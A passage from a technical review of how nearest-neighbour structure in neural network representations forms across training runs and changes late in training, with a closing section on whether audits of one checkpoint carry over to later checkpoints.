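Fine-tuning can bring back some of the early sensitivity. In Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers, longer pretraining generally made fine-tuning more stable, but the pattern was less consistent in language models. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a family of language models, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint had the largest barriers. OLMo, fine-tuned on mathematics problems, also sometimes became less stable with more pretraining. The researchers speculate that a model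 can become so specialised to its pretraining data that small changes disrupt it more. Changes made early in fine-tuning had larger effects than later ones, so each new stage of training may have its own sensitive period.

### Different histories, then identical training

Noise throughout a run can also make two networks differ at the end, so a final difference alone doesn't show that an early one lasted. A better test gives two networks different early training and then identical later training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, did this with small convolutional networks and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits.

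Mutlu measured the difference between representations as 1 minus CKA, averaged over two layers. Of 20 pairs of networks, 16 reached matching accuracy, meaning both networks scored at least 97% and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point, their average difference was 0.139, and paired networks disagreed on about 3% of test images. In five pairs that trained for longer, the difference was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. With so few pairs, the increase could be due to chance, but the difference showed no sign of shrinking towards zero.

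The networks held almost the same information about the digits. Mutlu trained probes, small classifiers that predict the digit from a network's representations. Probe accuracy differed between the two networks by only 0.09 percentage points with 500 labelled examples per digit, and by 0.58 points with 50. A probe with plenty of data only needs to find a boundary between the digits, so it can succeed on two representations that arrange the images within each digit differently.

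The result also held when both tasks had the same labels. In another five pairs, both tasks used all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, and the average difference when accuracy matched was 0.162. The type of unit may matter more. The original networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass no gradient back for them. With LeakyReLU units, which always pass some gradient, the difference after 50,000 updates was 0.115, against 0.155 for ReLU networks at the same learning rate. The difference fell in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to be sure of the cause.

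The experiment does not establish that the order of the tasks caused the lasting difference. If changing one weight at the start can lead to a different final network, then almost any early difference might leave a similar gap. The experiment lacks control pairs that learn the tasks in the same order but with differently shuffled batches. If those pairs also ended at about 0.14, the gap would reflect general sensitivity to noise rather than a special effect of the order.

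The shared training also made 128 passes over the same data, since it ran for 50,000 updates of 128 images each on a set of 50,000 images. A network that already classifies its training images almost perfectly gets little further training signal from them, so there may have been nothing to make the two representations more similar. Language models mostly train on new text, so they may behave differently.

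Two runs could differ permanently even if neither run's neighbours were permanent. For example, the two networks could share half of their neighbours at every checkpoint while each replaced its entire list several times.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, studied how history affects later movement. They trained four kinds of pretrained image network on a series of small classification tasks. After the first task, they split a network into two branches that learned different second tasks, and then gave both branches the same images in the same order. For each kind of second task, they found the 8 to 24 directions in which representations moved most while learning it. They called these directions a "scaffold". If the rows of a matrix D hold the later movements of a fixed set of images, after subtracting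 the average movement, and the columns of U are the directions of the scaffold, then the share of movement along the scaffold is

‖DU‖² / ‖D‖²

In all eight combinations of network and dataset, this share was higher for the scaffold of a branch's own second task than for the scaffold of the other branch's second task. Penalising movement along the scaffold also slowed learning on new tasks more than penalising movement in random directions, even when Deng and colleagues matched how much movement the penalties removed. The same data can therefore change two networks differently because of what each learned earlier.

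This is evidence that a network's training history affects how it changes later, but not that its early nearest neighbours persist. Continued movement along the same direction can stretch the representations and change which ones are closest to each other. A network could therefore keep moving along its early directions while its early neighbours are replaced.

### Runs that start from different weights

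Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, provide some of the best evidence on which similarities differ between runs. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. In each copy, they measured the distances between all pairs of 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, and then compared copies by the squared correlation between their distances.

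The copies were very similar in the first layer, but in the last layer the squared correlation between two copies averaged only 0.44. It rose to 0.88 when Mehrer and colleagues replaced the individual images with the average representation of each class. With Euclidean distance, the figures were 0.74 for images and 0.95 for classes. The arrangement of classes was therefore similar across copies, while the arrangement of images within each class varied much more.

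A likely reason is that the training objective rewards the network for separating cats from dogs but doesn't specify which cats should be close together. Suppose two networks separate the classes perfectly but arrange the images within each class independently. With 100 images per class, each image's ten nearest neighbours would all be from the right class, but the two networks' lists for the same image would share on average only 10/99 of their entries, or about 0.10. The real networks probably agree more than this, but the overlap can't be calculated from correlations between distances.

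The copies were most similar after the first epoch and then grew apart. From about epoch 50 of 350, each copy stayed more similar to its own earlier states than to the other copies, which is strong evidence that some run-specific structure lasts. This structure became visible much later than the two or three epochs that determined the basin in Fort and colleagues' networks. Some of the delay may be due to the spacing of checkpoints, since Mehrer and colleagues compared every epoch up to the tenth but only about every fiftieth after that.

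*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) shows the same pattern in two-dimensional maps of one layer at ten points in pretraining, for many runs that differ only in their seed. The runs' maps become distinct early and stay distinct. However, each map uses a projection fitted separately to its checkpoint, so the maps cannot show which individual points stayed neighbours.

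In language models, early differences seem less permanent, at least in the outputs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five PolyPythias runs at each of the five available sizes. They measured the difference between two runs' next-token predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p and q are the two runs' probabilities for a token. It is 0 when the predictions are identical.

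They found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all runs predict every token with roughly equal probability, so they change little relative to each other.
- From step 16 to 256, the runs become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they move apart as they start to use context, each in its own way.
- After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again.

Runs of the larger models converged again faster in the last phase. Runs of the smallest hardly converged and ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of rare tokens differed more between runs at the end than before training, when they agreed only because the runs had not yet learned anything. All the runs kept improving throughout, even while they were moving apart.

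The runs had diverged by step 2,000, but later training partly reversed this in the larger models, which is evidence against a permanent early split. Separate runs could still produce similar outputs while having different neighbours, so the comparison needs to be repeated with neighbour lists. The trend with size also comes from models far smaller than current ones.

### What overlap at the start predicts

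*To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) uses neighbour lists to study starting points. It introduces COMPASS, a score for predicting whether two models will combine well. One part of the score, the "start condition", is the neighbourhood overlap between the two models just before the next stage of training. This overlap is measured between networks with random weights if the models will be trained from scratch, or between two finished models if a small adapter will be trained to connect them.

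With k = 10, the overlap in nearest neighbours between untrained networks predicted the overlap between trained ones. The correlation was 0.69 across 21 pairs of image-model families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of language-model families. Despite these correlations, the overlaps themselves suggest that early neighbours do not persist.

| Networks compared | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
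| Two untrained networks of the same family | 0.83 on average | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Untrained networks of different families | 0.54 on average | about 0.35 |
| A trained network and an untrained one | 0.19 on average | 0.2 to 0.4 |

In the image models, on average about eight of the ten neighbours in a trained network were not neighbours in its untrained counterpart. The correlation must therefore come mostly from something other than surviving neighbours, most likely the architecture. Similar architectures produce similar neighbours before training and may also learn similar things. Since the correlation is between families, it is not evidence that the peculiarities of one random initialisation survive training.

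Gröger and colleagues also prove a theorem about the start condition. Suppose that each model has a target set of neighbours that its training objective favours. After T steps, the probability that at least one model is close to its target and that the two models' neighbour lists differ by at most η is at least

p − λ(1 − o)/η

Here o is the starting overlap for an input, p is the minimum probability that at least one model gets close to its target, and at most a share λ of the initial gap between the models is expected to remain. This omits a small smoothing constant. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.2 and η = 0.5, raising the starting overlap from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the guaranteed probability from 0.70 to 0.82.

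The theorem assumes that the expected gap is at most λ times the initial gap, and that λ shrinks towards zero with training. Two copies that begin with identical neighbours must then keep identical neighbours. The one-weight experiment suggests that this assumption fails at the start of training, when nearly identical copies developed different representations. A second version of the theorem allows for such cases by adding a noise term that does not depend on the initial gap. Both versions assume convergence, so neither is evidence about whether real runs converge.

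It is also doubtful that classifiers have a single target neighbour list. Mehrer and colleagues' results suggest that the objective does not determine how images are arranged within a class. If so, many different neighbour lists can satisfy the objective equally well.

### Shared and run-specific neighbours

Much of what a network learns does not depend on the run. Pythia and Mamba ended with highly overlapping token neighbours despite their different architectures, and image and language models share rough neighbourhoods even after Gröger, Wen and Brbić's correction for chance. In *Visual perception of liquids*, 100 copies of one network, trained with different starting weights and data orders, ended with very similar representations as measured by CKA, with first-layer scores only marginally below 1. Mehrer and colleagues' copies also agreed in the first layer and on the broad arrangement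 of classes, which CKA mostly measures, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, separated the shared part of a representation from the rest. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 from different starting weights, split each layer's representations into uncorrelated dimensions, and tested how well the other copies' activations could predict each dimension. Most dimensions scored near 0, so they were specific to one copy, but a small group scored near 1. The pattern was similar across 19 architectures and across nine versions of one architecture trained on different tasks.

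The shared dimensions tend to be those along which the inputs vary most, so they strongly influence Euclidean distances. They probably set the broad neighbourhood an input belongs to. The many run-specific dimensions could still determine which of several similar inputs is nearest.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes ten classifiers that differ in their seed and represent CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions. Automobiles and trucks were neighbouring classes in all ten, as were cats and dogs. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in only five, and in four of the others frogs lay between them. This example concerns classes, and two dimensions allow few alternative arrangements, but individual inputs also have some neighbours that recur across seeds and others that do not.

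A neighbour is shared if it appears on an input's list in nearly every run, and run-specific if it appears in only some. To measure this, count how many of R runs have candidate j on the input's list, and call this number mⱼ. The average overlap between two different runs is then

Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (k·R(R − 1))

In the toy legal example, suppose that tenancy case A's neighbour list is B and D in two runs and B and C in the other two. The average overlap is then (12 + 2 + 2)/24, or 0.67. B contributes 0.50 of this, and C and D together contribute only 0.17. B would be expected on the list whatever happened early in a run, so early events could only have decided between C and D.

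### Testing the claim on neighbour lists

There is good evidence that, in image classifiers, small early differences affect which of many similar solutions a network reaches, and that some of the resulting differences last. The stronger claim that early divergence fixes later neighbours goes beyond the evidence and is probably false as a general rule. Neighbours shared across runs develop regardless of early noise, and Fort and colleagues' late-spawned children continued to differ after the basin was fixed. Mehrer and colleagues found that run-specific structure can last for a long time, but none of these studies tracks the neighbours peculiar to one run from early training to the end.

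PolyPythias would allow a first test on neighbour lists without any new training. For each run, a researcher could compare the lists at an early checkpoint with the final lists of the same run and with the final lists of the other nine. If the early lists overlap more with their own run's final lists, some run-specific neighbours have survived. But the comparison can't identify which part of training fixed them, so a full test needs a spawning experiment:

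1. Choose a fixed reference set and record neighbour lists for several values of k throughout the parent's run.
2. Spawn several children at the start and after, for example, 1%, 5%, 25% and 50% of training.
3. Train every child to the end, along with several independent runs that have their own starting weights and data order.
4. Compare the final lists of siblings with each other, with those of the independent runs and with the parent's list at the moment of spawning.

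*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable way to branch one language model from another. The branch resumes from the parent's saved weights and optimiser state but reads the remaining text in a different order. The blocks of text are arranged so that both models have seen the same data at each evaluation point, so any difference between them comes from the order of the data, not its content.

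The overlap between siblings has to be compared with the overlap between independent runs, because even unrelated runs share some neighbours. The share of the remaining agreement that was fixed by the time of spawning is

(sibling overlap − independent overlap) / (repeat overlap − independent overlap)

where the repeat overlap is the score from measuring one checkpoint twice, which captures the noise floor. Suppose that independent runs overlap by 0.55 and repeat measurements by 0.98. If siblings spawned at 1% of training overlap by 0.60, the share is 0.05/0.43, or about 12%. If those spawned at 25% overlap by 0.85, it is about 70%. With these invented numbers, most of the run-specific agreement would be fixed between 1% and 25% of training. Late-spawned children also have less time to drift apart, so some of them should train for longer, as in Fort and colleagues' experiment.

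Siblings could agree closely even if early neighbours don't persist, because the parent's state could steer both children towards the same new neighbours, much as early learning steered later movement in Deng and colleagues' experiment. The decisive test tracks the neighbours that are on the parent's list at spawning but absent from the independent runs' lists at the same step. If these neighbours appear much more often in the children's final lists than in the independent runs', the early neighbours themselves have lasted. If they don't, but the siblings still agree, early training influenced the final neighbours without preserving the early ones.

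## What reorders neighbours late in training

Pythia's token neighbours matched Mamba's within the first 4% of Pythia's training, but they could still change afterwards. Developers cause some late changes by lowering the learning rate or changing the data. Other changes happen while the settings stay the same, because the training objective keeps acting on the representations after the network has learned most of its task. Almost none of the research on late changes measures neighbours, so its implications for neighbour lists are mostly inferences.

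### Lowering the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and developers usually lower it during a run, either gradually or in sudden drops. In *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021) tracked image classifiers trained with sudden drops. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly for 100 epochs. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and cut it to a fifth of its value every 30 epochs.

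Their measure is closer to a neighbour list than ordinary CKA is, because it links each image to only a few others. At each epoch, they wrote each image's representation as a weighted sum of a small number of other images' representations, and took the size of each weight as the "affinity" between the two images. They then used CKA to compare the table of affinities with the table from the final epoch. Unlike a neighbour list, this method may give no weight to a near-copy of an image already in the sum, and it counts a large negative weight as much as a large positive one.

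The similarity to the final epoch jumped at each drop in the learning rate, but less so in lower layers, which were already closer to their final state. When Saini and colleagues applied ordinary linear CKA to the same networks, the layers approached their final state much sooner. This suggests the links between individual images keep changing after the overall pattern of similarities has mostly settled.

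The images with the strongest affinity to a given image are also informative about how the network classifies it. One fully trained network labelled a photograph of a cat "bird" with 97% confidence. Of the eight images with the strongest affinity to that photograph, five were of birds, two of airplanes and one of a cat. In another network, the class with the greatest total affinity matched the network's own label for 98.3% of test images.

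Some of the jump may only be noise dying down. Random differences between batches keep pushing the weights away from their best values, and smaller steps reduce this jitter. Take a single weight on a curve of steepness h, as in the earlier example of overshooting. If each batch adds a random error with standard deviation σ to the gradient, the weight's typical distance from its best value settles at

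σ √(η / (h(2 − ηh)))

where η is the learning rate. At a steepness of 10, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces this distance from 0.1σ to 0.033σ, and it takes only a dozen or so steps. A much flatter direction behaves differently. At a steepness of 0.01, each step covers 0.1% of the remaining distance before the cut and 0.02% after it, so progress becomes five times slower.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, describe the same two effects in language models by comparing the loss to a river valley. The loss rises steeply up the hillsides and is flat along the river at the bottom. With large steps, the network bounces between the hillsides while it drifts downstream. When the steps shrink, it sinks towards the river. It can end up somewhere it had never been before, because the bouncing had kept it above the river.

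Their experiments fit this picture. Between two checkpoints taken while the learning rate is constant, the loss along the straight line joining the weights falls and then rises, as it would across a valley, while between two checkpoints taken as the learning rate falls, the loss declines smoothly. The learning rate in these experiments stays constant for most of the run and falls over roughly the last tenth, so if neighbours move when the weights sink towards the river, much of the reordering would happen then.

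Besides removing jitter, the drop in learning rate seems to let the network enter steeper regions of the loss landscape. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) tests how far the learning rate could rise at each checkpoint before training became unstable. Before a sudden drop, most checkpoints were close to that limit. If the landscape had not changed, a cut to 60% of the old rate would have left room for a 1.67-fold increase, but the median limit was only 1.3-fold. For a cut to 45%, the figures were 2.2 and 1.4. These smaller limits suggest that the landscape around the network had become steeper.

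Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also found that lowering the learning rate during pretraining leaves a model in a steeper region. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at different learning rates and compared them at equal loss. Higher rates rotated the main directions of the representations further from their original orientation. However, rotating the whole space would also increase this angle without changing any neighbours, so the result is weak evidence of new neighbours.

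Measures coarser than nearest neighbours give mixed evidence on how the final learning rate affects representations. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that last-layer vectors spread over fewer directions in runs that ended at a higher learning rate, but the cosine similarity between those vectors showed no consistent trend.

A researcher could separate jitter from real movement by averaging the weights of several checkpoints saved shortly before a learning-rate drop, which removes much of the jitter without further training. If the averaged network's neighbour lists overlap with the final lists about as much as the post-drop lists do, the drop mainly removed jitter.

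### Changing the data

Many developers change the data near the end of pretraining, as in the midtraining stage of Olmo 3. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu studied such a change in OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the same institute. They took 30 of its 267 checkpoints, half from the main stage and half from the second, and recorded each checkpoint's representations of 358 words in example sentences, such as "break" in "he finally got his big break".

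The test compares the shapes of two clouds of points by growing a ball around every point. As the balls grow and touch, separate clusters merge, and points arranged in a ring enclose a hole that later fills in. The test records the ball sizes at which clusters and holes appear and disappear, and turns them into a curve. In an example with 150 points per cloud, two clean rings produced a curve with two peaks, three clean rings produced three peaks, and three blurred rings produced only one.

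To decide whether two checkpoints differ, the program draws many random subsets of each cloud and calculates a curve for each subset. It then computes the energy statistic, a measure of how far apart the two groups of curves are. Next, it shuffles the curves between the groups B times and recalculates the statistic each time. If m of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

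(1 + m) / (B + 1)

Four of the 999 shuffles give a value that large, so the p-value is 0.005. Such a result would be unlikely if the two clouds had the same shape.

Ashoff and Rodu compared the main-stage checkpoints with the untrained model and found that the difference followed a general trend but varied irregularly from one checkpoint to the next. The pattern was clearer when they compared the second-stage checkpoints with the last main-stage checkpoint. The shapes differed while the learning rate was high and converged as it fell to zero.

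The second stage changed both the data and the learning rate, so the clearer pattern could come from either. The two stages also had different baselines. A cleaner experiment would branch four copies from one checkpoint:

- old data with a constant learning rate
- old data with a falling learning rate
- new data with a constant learning rate
- new data with a falling learning rate

Even then, this test would not identify neighbours. If "break" and "run" exchanged places in the cloud, its shape would be exactly the same.

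Another of their experiments gives better evidence that data alone can rearrange words. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on text that gave every word of interest the same false meaning, "to go to an aquarium". Stronger fine-tuning made the distances between the words more equal. If the distances were exactly equal, only noise would determine which word was nearest.

Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, tested a more ordinary change of data. They trained a seven-million-weight language model on English, then on either German or Finnish. For 20 English sentences, they calculated the cosine similarity between each sentence's vectors before and after training on the second language.

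| Layer | After German | After Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| First transformer layer | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Second transformer layer | 0.86 | 0.85 |

A cosine of 0.76 means a vector turned by about 40 degrees. These scores measure how far each vector turned, which doesn't show whether its neighbours changed. If the same rotation had turned every sentence's vector by 40 degrees, all the sentences would have kept their neighbours. The layer nearest the input drifted most, so new data may unsettle low layers even if they settled first on the old data.

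The experiment is too small to support much more. The model had trained on English for only 70 steps, so it was still far from finished learning English when the language changed. Each condition had one run, and no control run continued in English to show how much the vectors drift without a change of language. Benymon and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for English, but this altered the similarities in the transformer layers by less than 0.001.

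### Similarity by meaning and by next word

Neighbours can also change when the data and the objective stay the same. One theoretical reason is "neural collapse", which tends to occur when each input has a single correct label, all labels are equally common, and training drives the loss to almost zero. The representations of inputs with the same label then merge into one point, and the points for different labels end up equally far apart. In an image classifier, cars would then be no closer to trucks than to dogs.

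Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, found that similarity by meaning can appear first and then fade. Their simplest artificial language has two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels. Each of its 800 inputs consists of an ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant of a shape such as "small circle". A small transformer has to predict a label such as "red circle" from each input.

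They compared the dot products between all pairs of representations with two ideal patterns. In the first, similarity equals the number of attributes two inputs share. In the second, only inputs with the same label are similar. The match with the first pattern peaked around epoch 30 and was almost perfect in some models. It then declined, while the match with the second pattern grew until training ended at epoch 10,000. The largest models showed both effects most strongly.

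A rough calculation suggests why meaning comes first. Suppose the output vectors of the eight labels have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. "Red" occurs with four labels and "circle" with two, so in the first steps the vector for each moves towards the output vectors of all its labels. If the representation of a red circle is the sum of its colour and shape vectors, it contains its own label's output vector twice, and the output vectors of the other three red shapes and the blue circle once each. After collapse, the representation contains only its own label's output vector.

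| Compared with a red circle | Dot product early on | Dot product after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Another red circle | 8 | 1 |
| A red square | 6 | 0 |
| A blue circle | 4 | 0 |
| A blue square | 2 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified model that adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to length 1. Under certain assumptions, its first training step favours similarity by meaning, while its best possible solution has the collapsed arrangement. Without the rescaling, the model ended up organised by meaning, so the later stage depends on the architecture as well as the objective.

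A list of ten neighbours would probably miss this change. The 800 inputs include 100 red circles, so a red circle's ten nearest neighbours would all come from the other 99, both before and after collapse. The order changes further down the ranking, where red squares are no longer closer than blue squares. The change would appear only in lists of more than 99 neighbours or in a reference set with few inputs per label.

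Short lists can change when contexts with similar meanings have different next words. Consider three unfinished sentences, with the next word of each in brackets:

1. The tenant withheld rent because the boiler was (broken)
2. The tenant withheld rent because the heating was (faulty)
3. The museum returned the vase because its handle was (broken)

Suppose two contexts gain m points of similarity if they describe the same situation and n points if they have the same next word, where m and n are invented values.

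| Pair | What they share | Early (m = 0.8, n = 0.1) | Late (m = 0.3, n = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Situation | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 3 | Next word | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The nearest neighbour of the first context changes from the second context to the third as soon as n exceeds m. A lawyer would recognise the second context as a useful analogy to the first. The third replaces it only because the first and third contexts both continue with "broken".

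The third artificial language in the study has a conflict of this kind because contexts from the same category can have different next words. Again, the grouping by category weakened late in training, and a finer pattern based on labels grew. Narrow models, which have fewer dimensions, kept more of the grouping by category.

The effect is unlikely to be as strong in real language models, which see most of their text once, whereas these models made up to 10,000 passes over theirs. Many real contexts also have several plausible next words. The boiler and the heating could each be "broken" or "faulty", and this overlap would help keep the two tenancy contexts close. A milder version is still plausible near the output. Zhao and colleagues found that arrangement by label was generally strongest there, while similarity by meaning could remain visible in lower layers. An auditor interested in meaning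 therefore has reason to try a middle layer as well as the last one.

### Expansion and compression

Distances also change when representations spread over more directions or fewer. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* tracks this by the effective rank of the last layer's vectors. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th main direction, the effective rank is

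exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 2 for two directions with equal shares and about 1.4 for shares of 0.9 and 0.1. In the sequence of collapse, expansion and compression described earlier, it grew two- to threefold during the expansion. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

Compression can reorder neighbours because it shrinks some directions more than others, much as stretching one axis changed the nearest point in the earlier example. An increase in effective rank can also reorder them, but we can't tell from effective rank alone whether any neighbour list has changed.

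The same sequence of phases appears in a small mathematical model, but only when some tokens are more common than others and the representation has fewer dimensions than there are tokens. Common tokens separate first, and the model later has to fit rare ones into directions already in use. This may help explain why rare nouns in Pythia were still moving towards their plurals late in training.

A task may not require the directions that dominate distances. Pythia-1B answered 83.8% of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly with all directions available, 84.9% with the ten largest removed, and 22.5% with only those ten kept. The largest directions have the most influence on both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, so a change in them late in training could reorder many neighbour lists with almost no effect on the model's answers, at least on questions like these.

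### Stable patterns with changing contents

A summary measure of a network's representations can stop changing while the inputs responsible for it are still being replaced. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied large ResNets in which many consecutive layers have almost identical representations, as measured by CKA. These layers form a solid block on a chart that compares every pair of layers. The block comes from a small group of "dominant" images that produce much larger activations than the rest. The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another run of the same network. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three runs examined.

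In a 110-layer ResNet, the chart hardly changed after epoch 20 of 300, but the dominant images kept changing, and the representations in the block remained unlike their final state for much of the run. In a 164-layer network, one image that was dominant at the end lost its large activations at epochs 120 and 240. CKA showed that the network was very different from its final version at both points, even though epoch 240 was 80% of the way through training. Differences between runs began to form near the start, but the dominant images and representations within each run still changed later.

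How much this affects neighbours depends on the measure of closeness. Dominant images point in similar directions, but their vectors differ greatly in length. Suppose two of them lie at (100, 0) and (40, 0), and an ordinary image lies at (1, 1). By cosine similarity, the nearest neighbour of (40, 0) is the other dominant image. By Euclidean distance, it is the ordinary image, which is about 39 away, while the other dominant image is 60 away. If the dominant images lose their large activations, their own neighbour lists may change completely while most ordinary images keep their Euclidean neighbours. CKA gives the largest activations the most weight, so it could show a large change even if few neighbour lists change. Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small datasets, and language models may behave differently.

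Wilam found a similar mixture of stability and turnover in the neurons of the code model described earlier. In the main training period, turnover between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart fell from 0.54 to 0.19, after subtracting the noise level of 0.16. Over gaps of 50,000 to 100,000 steps, it fell from 0.53 to 0.35 on the same measure. Turnover never fell all the way to the noise level. Studies of neighbour lists could also use fixed gaps between checkpoints and subtract the noise level.

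*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) identifies some of the changes inside a language model after its accuracy levels off. A crosscoder is like the sparse autoencoders that McCann used, but researchers train it on several checkpoints at once, so that each recurring direction, or feature, has a counterpart at every checkpoint. They can then estimate how much switching off a feature would change the model's preference for the correct answer at each checkpoint.

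They applied this to Pythia-1B on questions about subject-verb agreement. Accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed roughly level, but the features behind the answers kept changing. The table shows how the total effect of four features was divided among three checkpoints.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
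|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| The singular noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |

Early features often responded to particular words or parts of words, and later ones to grammatical categories. Some features, such as the one for "woman", lost most of their influence and then regained part of it. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the middle layer's activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

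A new feature can reorder neighbours even if nothing else changes. Suppose an input's two nearest neighbours are at squared distances of 1.0 and 1.2. A feature of strength 0.5 then appears, at right angles to everything else, in the input and the second neighbour but not in the first. The squared distance to the first rises by 0.5² to 1.25, while the distance to the second stays the same, so the second becomes the nearest. The disappearance of a feature can also reorder neighbours. However, Bayazit and colleagues measured the effect of features on answers, and a feature can strongly affect an answer while contributing little to distances.

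Their results for BLOOM, a multilingual model, suggest how neighbours could be reordered late in training. At 6 billion tokens, many features responded to only one language. By 341 billion, the model used more of the same features across languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet, although its accuracy had levelled off by 55 billion. If these shared features also contribute enough to distances, an English sentence that had only English neighbours could gain French and Spanish ones long after the model's grammar scores had stopped improving.

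## Whether an audit of one checkpoint holds for later ones

An auditor who has examined one checkpoint needs to know which conclusions still apply after further training. No published study seems to have tested this directly by repeating a neighbour-based audit on successive checkpoints of a model. The closest evidence comes from probes, which also use a model's representations, and from one study that follows a model's behaviour case by case. How much this evidence helps depends on the kind of conclusion the auditor reached.

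### Three kinds of finding

An audit can identify the nearest precedent to a case, describe a pattern over many cases, or produce a classifier or threshold built on the representations. Further training can invalidate any one of these without invalidating the others.

Suppose an auditor reports that the model treats one case as the closest precedent for a new dispute. That precedent is at distance 1.00, the next nine neighbours lie between 1.05 and 1.30, and the eleventh is at 1.32. If training moves only the closest precedent, to 1.40, the overlap at k = 10 is 0.90, but the case that dropped out is the one the auditor named. If training moves it only to 1.10, the overlap is 1, but the report could still be wrong because another case could now be closest. Computing the overlap at k = 1 as well as k = 10 catches both problems.

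A pattern can hold through much more turnover. Suppose the auditor finds that 80% of the neighbours of tenancy disputes involve the same legal ground as the dispute itself, and that the reference set contains 200 cases about landlords who failed to make repairs. The ten neighbours of one repair dispute could include eight of these cases at one checkpoint and eight different ones at the next, with the other two replaced by new cases on other grounds. The share on the same ground would still be 80%, even though the overlap between the two lists would be 0.

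High overlap also limits how much a pattern can change. Each neighbour that leaves a list can change the share by at most one place in k, so if O is the mean overlap,

|later share − earlier share| ≤ 1 − O

With an overlap of 0.90, the 80% must therefore stay between 70% and 90%. This holds for any yes-or-no property of a pair of cases, such as whether both were decided on the same legal ground, as long as training cannot change it.

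A distance threshold can fail even if every neighbour list stays the same. For example, a search tool might refer a case to a lawyer whenever the nearest precedent is more than 2.5 away. In the toy example of five cases, B was A's nearest neighbour at both checkpoints, but the distance between them grew from 2.1 to 3.0. The tool would start referring A to a lawyer even though A's nearest precedent had not changed.

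The success of an old linear probe on a new checkpoint is only indirect evidence that neighbours have lasted, and its failure does not prove that they have changed. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If it reads only the first coordinate, it can tell (3, 0) from (−3, 0). If the whole space then rotates by 90 degrees, the points move to (0, 3) and (0, −3) and the probe gives both a score of 0, although all the neighbour lists are unchanged. Inputs can also move along directions the probe ignores, which can change their neighbours without changing the probe's scores.

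### Probes carried forward through pretraining

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a checkpoint would answer a question correctly. They wanted to monitor models quickly during training, and reading a model's representations of the questions takes much less time than generating and marking answers to a full set of tests. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. For each question, the researchers sampled eight answers from the checkpoint and counted the question as solved if at least half were right.

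They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen solved question higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Suppose a probe gives two solved questions 0.9 and 0.4, and two unsolved ones 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four solved-unsolved pairs, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

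A probe trained on the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 at step 200,000 scored 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last checkpoint in the series. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 scored 0.78 on the last checkpoint, so the early probe kept about 90% of the later probe's advantage over guessing. The result for Apertus, an open 8-billion-weight model, was similar but slightly weaker. A probe trained at step 400,000 scored 0.74 on the final checkpoint, at step 2,627,000, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on that final checkpoint.

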